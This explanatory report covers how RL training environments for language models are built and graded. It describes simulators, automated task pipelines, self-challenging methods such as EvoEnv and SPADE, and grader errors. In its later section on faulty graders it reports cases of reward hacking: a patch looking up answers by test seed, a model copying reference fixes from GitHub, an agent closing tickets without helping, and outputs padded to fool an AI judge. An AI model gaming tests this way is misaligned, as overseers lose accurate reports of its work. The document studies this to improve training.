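The speed-ups are for training, except HalfCheetah's, which is for the simulator alone. The largest one is somewhat misleading, because the original battle simulator was built as a server for human players, not for training. The new version's $6 cost is extrapolated from five of about 30 modules. The card game is the best evidence that the model can do more than recall published code, because the game's only reference version was private.

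All five simulators eventually passed, so there is no rejection rate. The claim of equivalence is weakest for HalfCheetah. Karten and colleagues set a margin of 100 points, but networks trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points in that version and 1,133 in the original, a difference of 107. Scores also varied by several hundred points between runs, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

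These experiments measured speed and accuracy but did not test whether a learner became better at anything new. Faster simulation would also have limited value for language models. Removing simulation entirely would double training speed if it took half of the training time, and increase it tenfold if it took 90%. Simulation's share of training time falls as the learner grows. With networks of 200 million weights, the fast simulators took up no more than 4% of it, and language models are far larger. Faster environments would help them mainly where the environment is slow, for example when each attempt has to install a program and run thousands of tests.

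### When a language model plays the environment

A developer can use a language model to simulate software instead of writing it. The model being trained sends a tool call, and the simulating model generates a plausible response. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the choice as a trade-off between the reliability of code and the almost unlimited variety of neural models. A language model can respond to an action that no programmer foresaw, which makes it attractive when the real software is closed or would take too long to copy. It can also reduce running costs. *daVinci-Env* describes SWE-World, in which a trained model predicts what a coding container would have returned, so the developer doesn't need to maintain the containers.

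The main drawback of simulation is inconsistency. A simulated shop may confirm an order and then, ten steps later, have no record of it. A grader also has no database to inspect. Simulation can also take a lot of compute, because every step requires a call to the simulating model. Wang and colleagues' full training run involved about 98,000 rollouts. They measured an average of 8.5 steps per rollout with a stronger model, and at that rate a simulator would have had to answer more than 800,000 calls.

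They compared the two approaches by using GPT-5 to simulate the same applications, with the same tasks and tools. Training with code gave better overall results on all three benchmarks for all three sizes of model. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, scored 36.7% on τ²-bench before training, 39.0% after training with code and 31.4% after training with the simulator. Training with the simulator did raise its BFCL score from 61.3% to 67.7%, but training with code raised it to 70.2%. The unusual interface affected both approaches equally, so it doesn't undermine this comparison.

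Many environments combine code with language models. EnvScaler keeps the records in code and has a language model play the customer, who reveals what they want bit by bit. This division is sensible because human behavior is hard to program and doesn't need to be perfectly consistent.

Code can be consistent but unrealistic. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their applications lack the delays and network faults of real systems and may implement business rules incorrectly. Li and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure how realistic, varied and complex it is.

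### How much of the building AI does now

AI and automated scripts already build most public coding tasks. In July 2026 the company Prime Intellect released a collection of more than 365,000 tasks for software engineering, command-line work and web research, gathered from 23 existing sets. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* calls them environments, but most are separate tasks in the sense used here. About 199,000 of them concern software engineering, and two thirds of those come from SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, all built by automated pipelines. SWE-bench Verified, which people checked by hand, contributes 500.

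The total overstates how much independent practice the collection offers. SWE-smith alone provides 83,519 tasks, but an earlier version of it drew on only 128 repositories, by Zhao and colleagues' count. Scale-SWE provides 17,202 tasks, although its makers reported 100,000. Prime Intellect also found that each set had its own grading scripts and failed in its own ways, so engineers still had to make the sets work together.

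AI model developers use similar methods. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a pipeline that works out how to install a repository, generates the commands for running its tests, and has a language model write the code that reads the results. The company also built a pipeline for command-line tasks and a slide-making environment that checks the slides' layout. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek also generated thousands of environments for its V3.2 model. These accounts show that developers have automated much of the work on code, but they don't include how many hours people spent on that work or what share of all training tasks came from it.

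The raw material also contains human labour that is easy to overlook. Programmers wrote the 6 million pull requests behind Scale-SWE, and their fixes prove that its tasks can be solved. Agent World Model needed almost no human-made material, but its tasks are not guaranteed to be solvable.

For office work, the evidence comes mostly from companies that sell human labour. Brendan Foody reported that experts worked 2.5 million hours for his own company, Mercor, in the second quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. One quarter's figure doesn't show whether the hours are growing, and it may include work other than building environments. In December 2026, the data company iMerit was still advertising tasks written by experts and data curated by people in its *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, but the advertisement doesn't show how much customers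 bought.

### Replacing experts or making them worth hiring

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a task and spends most of that time on the emails and contracts that surround the problem. If an AI model drafts those documents, the lawyer may need only four hours. A laboratory that buys the same number of tasks then needs 60% fewer hours of lawyers' time. But each task is also cheaper, so the laboratory may buy more of them. If it buys more than two and a half times as many, the total hours rise and, at a constant hourly wage, so does its spending on experts.

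There are reasons to expect higher spending. Laboratories have trouble getting enough good tasks, so an expert who produces two and a half times as many per hour is worth more to them. If Foody is right that models can't reliably spot mistakes beyond their own ability, people will spend a larger share of their time on rubrics and checking as AI takes over the sample data and software.

In coding, by contrast, four students checked 100 of Scale-SWE's 100,000 tasks, and no one needed to write a rubric because the tests came from existing fixes. Without automation, Zhao and colleagues would probably have made a much smaller set, so even in this case we can't conclude that AI displaced 8,000 hours of human work.

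AI could be replacing people in coding while laboratories hire more experts in law, finance and medicine. But a general increase in demand, or tasks taking longer to write as models improve, could produce the same total hours at Mercor. Distinguishing these explanations would require quarterly figures for expert hours per accepted task in each field.

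## How models set their own challenges and learn from environment feedback

In *self-challenging training*, the model being trained, or a copy of it, also sets the tasks, and the environment's response determines the reward. Constructed tasks stop being useful once the model has mastered them, but a model that sets its own tasks could in principle keep making them harder as it improves.

The two approaches differ in who chooses the task, what determines the reward, whether the difficulty adapts to the learner, and what the developer can reuse. For a repair task from GitHub, agents that aren't in training choose the task, tests determine the reward, the difficulty is fixed, and the developer can reuse the task. In self-challenging training, the learner chooses the task, but the reward must still come from running something. This excludes methods such as R-Zero that treat the model's own votes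 as the correct answer. Adaptive difficulty alone doesn't make training self-challenging, since the hand-written environments in *RLVE* also get harder as the model improves.

The idea of a model setting its own challenges is older than language models. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so the games never became too easy. Fixed rules made this much simpler, because they determined every legal move and winner, so no game could be impossible or wrongly scored. A language model has to invent both the task and the way to judge it, and can get either wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *SPADE* that the goal is also broader, because the model needs general ability on open-ended problems instead of skill at one game.

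### One model in two roles

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, set itself tasks in four environments: calculation tools, web browsing, and customer service for a shop and an airline. The model first tries out the tools, for example to see which orders exist. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three failure cases. A script runs the checking program on these examples and keeps the task only if the solution passes and all three failure cases fail.

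Only 5.2% of the tasks in the shop survived. Requiring an example solution removes many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist. But it also makes overly lenient checking programs more likely to survive, including some that accept an attempt that does nothing. The failure cases remove those programs. One of the researchers then examined 50 attempts at surviving tasks and found no false successes. Many failures still weren't the model's fault, usually because the instruction left something out, such as which order to return.

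The same model then made 12,000 attempts at 800 of its tasks and trained on the successful attempts. Its average success rate on existing benchmark tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote only the instructions and judged its own attempts, raised the average to only 12.9%. The average reached 32.2% when the small model trained on attempts at its tasks by a stronger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

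The challenger did not learn in these experiments, so the tasks did not become harder as the solver improved. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained both the challenger, called the proposer, and the solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and running the program gives the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, and the input is 4. The solver may have to predict the output, 9, find an input that produces 9, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python can check each answer.

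The proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate:

reward = 1 − pass rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds

The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it completes seven times. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for tasks that the solver can only just do.

*Absolute Zero* trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems, although it started from a different version of Qwen. No one supplied problems for the *Absolute Zero* model, but it had learned from a great deal of human-written code in pretraining.

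The benefit depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary RL on existing mathematics problems.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

In *Absolute Zero*, each proposal is a single puzzle. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, describe EvoEnv, a system in which the model writes whole environments, each able to produce any number of puzzles. An environment is a short Python program that does three things:

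- It generates a problem from a random seed and a difficulty setting, and computes a reference answer.
- It turns the problem into a written prompt.
- It scores the solver's response.

In one of the simplest environments, the solver has to sort a list of numbers. The program picks random numbers between 0 and 99, sorts them with Python's built-in function, and compares the result with the solver's answer. A model can write this program in a few lines, but it is much more likely to make mistakes when it sorts a long list in text, without running code. The same model can therefore write an environment that it can't reliably solve.

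A subset-sum problem asks for numbers from a list that add up to a target. If the list is 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and the target is 21, then 8 and 13 is one answer, and 3, 8 and 10 is another. The program picks the solution first, adds its numbers to get the target, and then mixes them with other numbers, so it doesn't have to solve the problem it sets. To check a response, it confirms that the numbers come from the list and add up to the target. A list of 24 numbers has almost 17 million possible subsets, but checking a response means looking at only one of them.

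Shi and colleagues call this gap "solve–verify asymmetry" and argue that it keeps training useful as the model improves. The gap has a different cause in each example. Sorting is hard for the solver only because it has to work in text, and would be trivial if it could run code. Subset-sum is harder to solve than to check even for a computer, although small cases are easy. Both tasks also need a rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and EvoEnv has not been shown to work for open-ended judgement.

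### How EvoEnv decides what to keep

The model starts with ten example environments, including sorting, subset-sum and finding the critical links in a network. It writes new ones in the same format, and each has to pass five automatic checks:

1. The code is valid Python and has the required parts.
2. It runs with several seeds and difficulty settings.
3. The same seed always gives the same problem and answer.
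4. Different seeds and settings give different problems and answers.
5. The scorer accepts the reference answer, rejects altered or malformed ones, and doesn't reveal the answer.

An environment can pass all five checks and still be wrong. For example, the prompt might describe a shortest-route problem while the code computes a different route. The model therefore reviews the code and some sample problems three times, and rejects the environment if it finds a likely bug in any review. The results determine only whether the environment is used in training, not the model's reward for writing it, so the model has no direct incentive to write code that fools its own reviewer.

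This step is essential because many faulty environments pass the automatic checks. Shi and colleagues had the stronger GPT-5.4 inspect 79 environments that had passed, and it labelled 35 of them faulty. One review by the small model caught 12 of the 35. The three-review rule caught 30 and wrongly rejected five sound environments, so by GPT-5.4's labels, about a tenth of the environments it accepted were still faulty. The next filter, which measures difficulty, may miss these, because an environment that marks some correct answers wrong can still seem suitably hard.

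EvoEnv measures an environment's difficulty by having the solver attempt eight of its problems, once each. It discards the environment if all eight attempts succeed or all fail. Otherwise, the reward for writing the environment is highest when the pass rate is close to 0.3. Shi and colleagues chose a target below 0.5 because the solver would soon master environments that it already solved half the time. With only eight attempts, EvoEnv will discard an environment with a true pass rate of 0.05 about 66% of the time.

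Finally, EvoEnv checks for novelty. A separate small model measures how similar the new prompt and the new code are to those of earlier environments, on a scale where 1 means identical. EvoEnv rejects the environment if the two similarities average 0.8 or more. An exact copy of old code can therefore pass if its prompt has a similarity below 0.6. Shi and colleagues accept some such variants because a new description of the same problem can still be useful practice. Original environments also earn a bonus, which grows when recent ones have been repetitive.

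The same model learns from both roles. After several rounds of use, an environment leaves the training pool and can serve as an example for writing new ones. In a run of 100 training steps, the model wrote about 12,800 candidates, and 840 entered the pool. The model also got better at writing candidates, and the share that passed validation rose from 42% in the first ten steps to 63% in the last ten. The collection was fairly narrow, though, as 68% of the new environments involved number theory.

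### A small gain on a model that was already good

Shi and colleagues compared EvoEnv with RL on the fixed set of mathematics problems from *DAPO* and with RL on the fixed set of hand-written environments from *RLVE*. The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly competition mathematics.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
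| *DAPO* problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| *RLVE* environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most interesting, because this model had already received extensive reasoning training. Both fixed sets lowered its score, while EvoEnv raised it from 72.4 to 74.8. But the gain is small, and a model with 4 billion weights is tiny by current standards. About 60% of the gain comes from three tests that the researchers ran only once. On one of these, from a 2023 mathematics contest, a single problem is the difference between 97.5% and 100%.

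The comparison with fixed material also has limits. After training on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 78.8% to 65.4% on a 2025 mathematics contest. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to problems that no longer suited the model, but such a large drop in the subject it was practising could also mean that the training settings were wrong for the model. The comparison with *RLVE* matches the number of training steps, not the compute. At each step, EvoEnv could use up to 1,024 attempts to measure difficulty, twice the 512 that trained the solver, and it also needed compute to write and review environments. The results therefore don't give a compute multiplier.

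Another measurement also suggests that harder environments help. While Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with EvoEnv, its average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the environments were getting harder. Meanwhile, its accuracy on 50 unfamiliar *RLVE* environments rose by 8 points, while a model trained on a fixed set barely improved. Difficulty and variety both mattered, since the gain on Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell to 0.5 points without the reward for validity and difficulty, and to 0.6 points without the novelty bonus.

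### Training the designer with hints

EvoEnv looks for environments that the solver sometimes fails. But a low pass rate can't distinguish a problem that the solver is about to learn from one that is merely confusing. SPADE, from August 2026, tries to separate the two with hints. One model acts as both designer and solver. The designer writes an environment, often one that takes several turns, along with a hint that explains the main idea without giving the answer. The solver then attempts the environment with and without the hint:

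regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

In an example about tuning audio settings, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. If the solver always succeeds, or fails even with the hint, the regret is zero. Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the solver succeeds about half the time, so SPADE still relies heavily on a simple difficulty target.

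The designer also receives outside documents, such as science textbooks and mathematics pages, and a memory of earlier environments that had high regret. The documents make SPADE more like the pipelines that build tasks from outside material. It still counts as self-challenging training because the documents supply only subject matter, and the learner chooses the task and writes its grader.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. The largest, with 30 billion weights, improved its average score on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training in the *RLVE* environments. It gained 8.1 points, more than the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which gained 5.2 and 5.7. However, about four fifths of the largest model's gain came from four sets of puzzles, which resemble the games it trained on. On the other four tests, in mathematics, science and coding, it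 gained an average of 2.9 points, close to EvoEnv's result.

The same experiments include a rare direct comparison with constructed tasks. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, wrote a fixed set of environments from the same kind of documents. Training on these gave a score of 53.0, a gain about a third as large as SPADE's. This suggests that a weaker designer that adapts to the learner can be more useful than a stronger one that doesn't. But the GPT-5.5 set also lacked the memory of past environments, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. With neither the memory nor training for the designer, SPADE scored 40.5, well below the untrained model, so letting a model write its own environments doesn't guarantee improvement.

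### Two borderline cases

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes existing environments instead of writing new ones. An AI agent watches the learner attempt a task, diagnoses a weakness, and adds a layer of code that alters the starting state or the available actions. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the agent can hide the mug in a drawer so the learner has to search for it. If a coding model submits fixes without testing them, the agent can block submissions until the model has run the tests. The agent then checks the new version with fresh attempts. The task keeps its original grader, which avoids the risk of writing a faulty new one.

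In most of the EnvHarness experiments, the agent choosing the challenges used the same model as the learner, so the model was in effect setting its own challenges. These experiments turned past attempts into written advice for later ones, without changing the model's weights. With this advice, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 52.6% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.9% using advice from the original environments and 47.7% with no advice. Repeated runs varied by about 2.7 points, so the gain over advice from the original environments could be chance. In a small RL test, the average on household tasks rose from 85.5% to 88.4%, although the score on unfamiliar kinds of task fell slightly. There is little evidence yet that EnvHarness works for training.

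Microsoft's *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is further from the definition because it is distillation on constructed tasks, in which the learner chose nothing and copied a stronger model. A team of AI agents built copies of applications such as email, banking and a lodging site. GPT-5.4 then attempted the tasks, and a 9-billion-weight model learned from the successful attempts. The smaller model's average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4.

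When the learner fails, other agents check whether the fault lies in the model, the task, the grader or the application, and their findings guide repairs. On the lodging site, they found that agents couldn't set the number of guests, which made many bookings impossible. After two rounds of repairs, a model trained on the site's tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. But each model attempted tasks from its own version of the site, so some of the rise may come from easier or fairer tasks.

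Pandya and colleagues also ran RL in five of the applications, which raised the score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The reward was based largely on the environment's database, but the task set was fixed, so this was ordinary RL on constructed tasks. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Who chooses the task | What decides the reward | Whether difficulty follows the learner | What is reused |
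|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub repair tasks | Agents working from past fixes | Tests | No | The task |
| Self-Challenging Agents | A fixed copy of the learner | A checking program | No | The task |
| Absolute Zero | The learner | Running the program | Yes | Past puzzles, as examples and practice |
| EvoEnv | The learner | The environment's scorer | Yes | An environment that generates new problems |
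| SPADE | The learner, using outside documents | The environment's code | Yes | Environments, for a few steps and then as examples |
| EnvHarness | Usually a copy of the learner, altering existing tasks | The original grader | Yes | The existing environment and grader |
| Echoverse | Separate building agents | Mainly the application's database | Only between rounds | The application and its tasks |

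The first and third questions distinguish the methods best, because nearly all the methods base the reward on running code and all of them reuse something.

### Whether the gains continue

Self-challenging training would be most useful if it kept working after a model had run out of fixed tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off on tests similar to its training puzzles, while the larger models were still improving after 200 steps. A small model may run out of useful puzzles to propose or be unable to learn more from them.

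SPADE gives the best evidence on what causes a plateau. When either the outside documents or the memory was removed, performance peaked after about 111 steps and then declined. With the fixed GPT-5.5 set, it peaked at about 175. The complete system performed best late in its 400-step run. The documents mattered because the designer began to repeat itself without them. By one measure of diversity, 100 environments were equivalent to 68 distinct ones with the documents and 4 without them. At one point, the designer without documents wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

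Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even in the complete system, the designer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express, a constraint they call the "invisible leash". Outside documents ease this limit by supplying new subjects, but they don't make the model a better programmer. Training might do that, as EvoEnv's rising validation rate suggests, but that run lasted only 100 steps.

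Adapting existing environments may also delay a plateau. With *EnvHarness*, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.7% to 54.8% as the number of altered environments grew to 300, and was still rising. Using 300 original environments gave 52.1%, and 300 synthetic ones gave 50.4%. In Echoverse, by contrast, more practice on the same tasks soon stopped helping outside the simulated applications. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 6,400 to about 20,000 raised scores in those applications, but scores on one test on live websites barely changed and scores on another fell. Adding new applications continued to help.

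These results are encouraging because they show that methods that keep changing the tasks can delay a plateau, but the runs are too short to show whether these methods can prevent one.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

A model that already solves a problem once in ten attempts can learn to solve it every time. This makes the model more useful, but it differs from learning to solve a problem the model could not solve before. Researchers try to distinguish the two by comparing pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing skills more reliable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for a large k stays about the same.

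Zhou and colleagues report that across their four workspaces, pass@1 rose from 12.0% to 23.5% and pass@4 from 27.9% to 41.3%, so the model solved a wider range of tasks within four attempts. But in the airline workspace, pass@1 rose from 2.5% to 4.2% while pass@4 stayed at 10.0%, as would happen if the model had only become more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

Four attempts are too few to settle the question. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 30%. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts then rises from 34% to 76%, even though it could sometimes solve the problem before training. Success on problems that the original model had failed hundreds of times would be stronger evidence.

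Self-set tasks may do more than sharpen a model's old skills, even though RL strengthens only what the model can already do occasionally, because it learns only from tasks where some attempts succeed. The updates build on each other. After learning one step reliably, the model may begin to succeed at a longer task that it used to fail every time, and that task can then enter training. Running code also gives the model new information, since a program can compute an answer that the model couldn't have reached in text.

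Sharpening seems to explain much of the largest gains. In *Absolute Zero*, the 7-billion-weight coding model practised only on code, but its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points and its coding average by 5.0. Code puzzles are unlikely to have taught it so much mathematics, so training probably drew out knowledge it already had. The model had not yet been through the usual post-training, which can have a similar effect. The general-purpose version of the same Qwen model scores 27.5 in mathematics before post-training and 37.0 after it.

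Models that have already been post-trained have less latent ability left to elicit, and they gained less. SPADE raised its largest model's scores on two mathematics contests by only about one point each, and EvoEnv raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score by 2.4 points. SPADE's much larger gains on puzzles could reflect new skills, but the solver had also trained on similar games for 400 steps. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that their model improved mostly in the workspaces where it had trained.

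## What goes wrong when models write the tests and the data

A model that rarely solves a task can earn much of its reward by mistake. Suppose it truly solves 2% of its attempts, and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts there are then 200 real solutions and 196 false passes, so about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If p is the true success rate, f is the share of failures that the grader accepts, and the grader accepts every correct attempt, then

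wrong share of rewarded attempts = f(1 − p) ÷ (p + f(1 − p))

The same grader does far more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones:

| True success rate | Wrong share of rewarded attempts, if the grader accepts 2% of failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

More compute doesn't help, because a hundred times as many attempts produce a hundred times as many false passes. Letting a model retry until the grader accepts its work has the same problem. At a 2% success rate, the accepted answer is wrong about half the time, however many times the model retries. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that false passes limit what this method can achieve with any amount of compute.

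Filtering tasks by pass rate doesn't help either. If the tests for an impossible task wrongly pass 2% of attempts, the task looks the same as a hard one that the model solves 2% of the time. Many developers look for a minimum pass rate of about 2%.

### Faults in tasks that people had already checked

Graders also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve reliably. But the roughly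 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the audit did not cover the rest.

The same benchmark also accepts incorrect patches (proposed code changes). *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the problems. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had previously passed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

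Such patches end up in training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and that a developer then used to train an open coding agent. All of them differed from the known fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. One patch checked for the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. No person checked the verdicts, but further reviews by Claude models gave similar rates, from 6.4% to 10.5%.

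Sometimes the model can find the answer instead of solving the problem. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved, and copying earned full marks. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those problems, so it could have solved many of them without copying.

Simulated office software can also teach agents the wrong behavior. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* draws on years of reading rollouts, including for Google's Gemini models. In one example, a mock sales database returns outdated records when it is busy. The agent makes a sensible decision based on those records, gets a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer-support environment rewards the agent for marking a ticket "resolved",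 so it learns to close tickets without helping the customer.

Auriel W advises developers to fix the environment first if it causes more than 5% of attempts to fail. That threshold may be too lenient for hard tasks. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and faults turn 5% of its failures into passes, there would be more than two false passes for every real solution.

Some tasks are impossible as written. In OpenAI's audit, one description specified a single repair to a mathematics program, but the tests checked for three. If every attempt at such a task fails, the developer only wastes compute, but if one passes, the model has probably found the answer in some other way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a required option recalled from the program's release notes.

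OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken.

Training tasks usually get less scrutiny than benchmarks. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from three public training sets, including Scale-SWE. All of them had passed the usual before-and-after check against the known fix. An AI agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and on 5,351 tasks (30%) such a patch earned full marks. The students who had examined 100 of Scale-SWE's tasks found 94 valid. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 30% covers all three sets, but trying to fool a grader probably reveals more flaws than reading the task does.

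### When a false pass harms the model

If half of the rewarded attempts are wrong, it may seem that the model should learn nothing. But random errors mostly cancel out. On average, a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one by

1 − false-pass rate − false-rejection rate

With a false-pass rate of 2% and no false rejections, the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong attempts is 0.98, almost as large as with a perfect grader. The wrong attempts that happen to pass have little in common, so training doesn't consistently reinforce any one mistake. A mistake that passes every time is more dangerous because training does reinforce it consistently. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time and uses a trick that always fools the grader another 2% of the time. If training raises the probability of both by the same factor, the model could end up cheating on half its attempts while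 nearly all of them pass.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can halt progress or destroy earlier gains. In one experiment it describes, the grader accepted any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python". The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. In another, an AI judge tended to approve anything that looked like the start of careful reasoning, and eventually 94% of the model's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

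Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are more optimistic in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on short Python problems and reversed all the scores in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the average result was within one point of normal training, although the loss could be as large as 2.9 points given the uncertainty. When a small AI model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 0.70, compared with 0.90 with real tests. All three researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data, but this second result counts against the claim in their title.

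Errors in real test suites aren't random, but they are harder to exploit than the word "python". Zhang compared two sets of tests for the same 250 short Python problems, one with about three tests per problem and the other with about 100. The weaker tests raised the training score by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes contained real bugs. But on new problems, the two versions of the model ended 0.2 points apart. False passes did not become more common during training, which suggests that the model kept making its old mistakes rather than learning to exploit the tests.

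Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect on repository repairs. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests had accepted wrong patches, then trained a model with 4 billion weights on those tasks with either the old or the new tests. The model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the new tests, but never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. The better tests therefore had a multiplier of at least 1.75, measured in training steps.

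Most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single training run, so the true multiplier could be smaller. The results may also differ from Zhang's because every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had a known weakness, and a repair to a large program can be wrong in more ways than a short function can. Zhang's result is more reliable, but the models and problems were so small that it is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

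### Models that check models

If people struggle to write good tests, models may too. Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct fix. An AI judge then decided which tests worked, but running them showed that it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be settled this way.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise found that model-written graders err mainly by rejecting correct work. The model has to write the grader before it sees any attempts, so it may insist on details that the task leaves open. Their system gives the model a description of the evidence available to the grader, a library of rules for the field, and principles for writing good checks. On a customer-service benchmark, this raised agreement with the official grader from 0.56 to 0.79, on a scale where 0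 is chance and 1 is perfect. On command-line tasks, agreement reached only 0.47.

A more reliable method is to keep a new test only if it accepts a known correct solution and rejects a known wrong one. Using this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches found in training data. The rule suits tasks from GitHub but is harder to apply to invented applications, whose tasks have no known solution.

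When a model judges an answer directly, it more often errs by accepting wrong work. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems. A simple program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. This matters for office work, where developers often have to rely on an AI judge with a rubric.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same faults. Three reviewers that each miss 30% of faults will all miss only 2.7% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if their errors are identical. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Repeated reviews can catch careless slips, as in EvoEnv's admission checks, but they are less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the builder.

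Some methods have no outside grader and treat the model's most common answer as correct. If the model answers 12 in five of eight attempts and 14 in the other three, training rewards 12 even when 14 is right, and the model becomes even more likely to answer 12 in the next set of attempts. Shi and colleagues object to such methods because the reward changes along with the model it is supposed to guide.

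Majority voting can work well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts disagreed with the wrong majority and received no reward. As the model becomes more consistent, more of its wrong attempts match the wrong majority and are rewarded. In another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Using correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse, but only when the experimenters chose those problems carefully rather than at random.

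### Model collapse

Repeated training on model-written data can also reduce variety. In *model collapse*, quality falls over successive generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases tend to disappear first. If one sentence in 10,000 uses a rare dialect, and a model writes 10,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses it, leaving the successor no examples to learn from. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this early loss from late collapse, in which the output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

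Whether training on model-written data causes model collapse depends largely on whether the developer keeps the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses a series of simple linear models. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error grows without limit. If developers instead add the new data to all the earlier data, including the original human data, the error stays below a fixed bound.

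That bound gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. By the nth generation, the newest data make up only 1/n of the total, so their noise adds error proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its original level. Human data can therefore become a tiny share of the total without the error growing without limit. *Position* (2025) adds that some versions of this result hold only if the amount of synthetic data produced in each generation doesn't grow too quickly.

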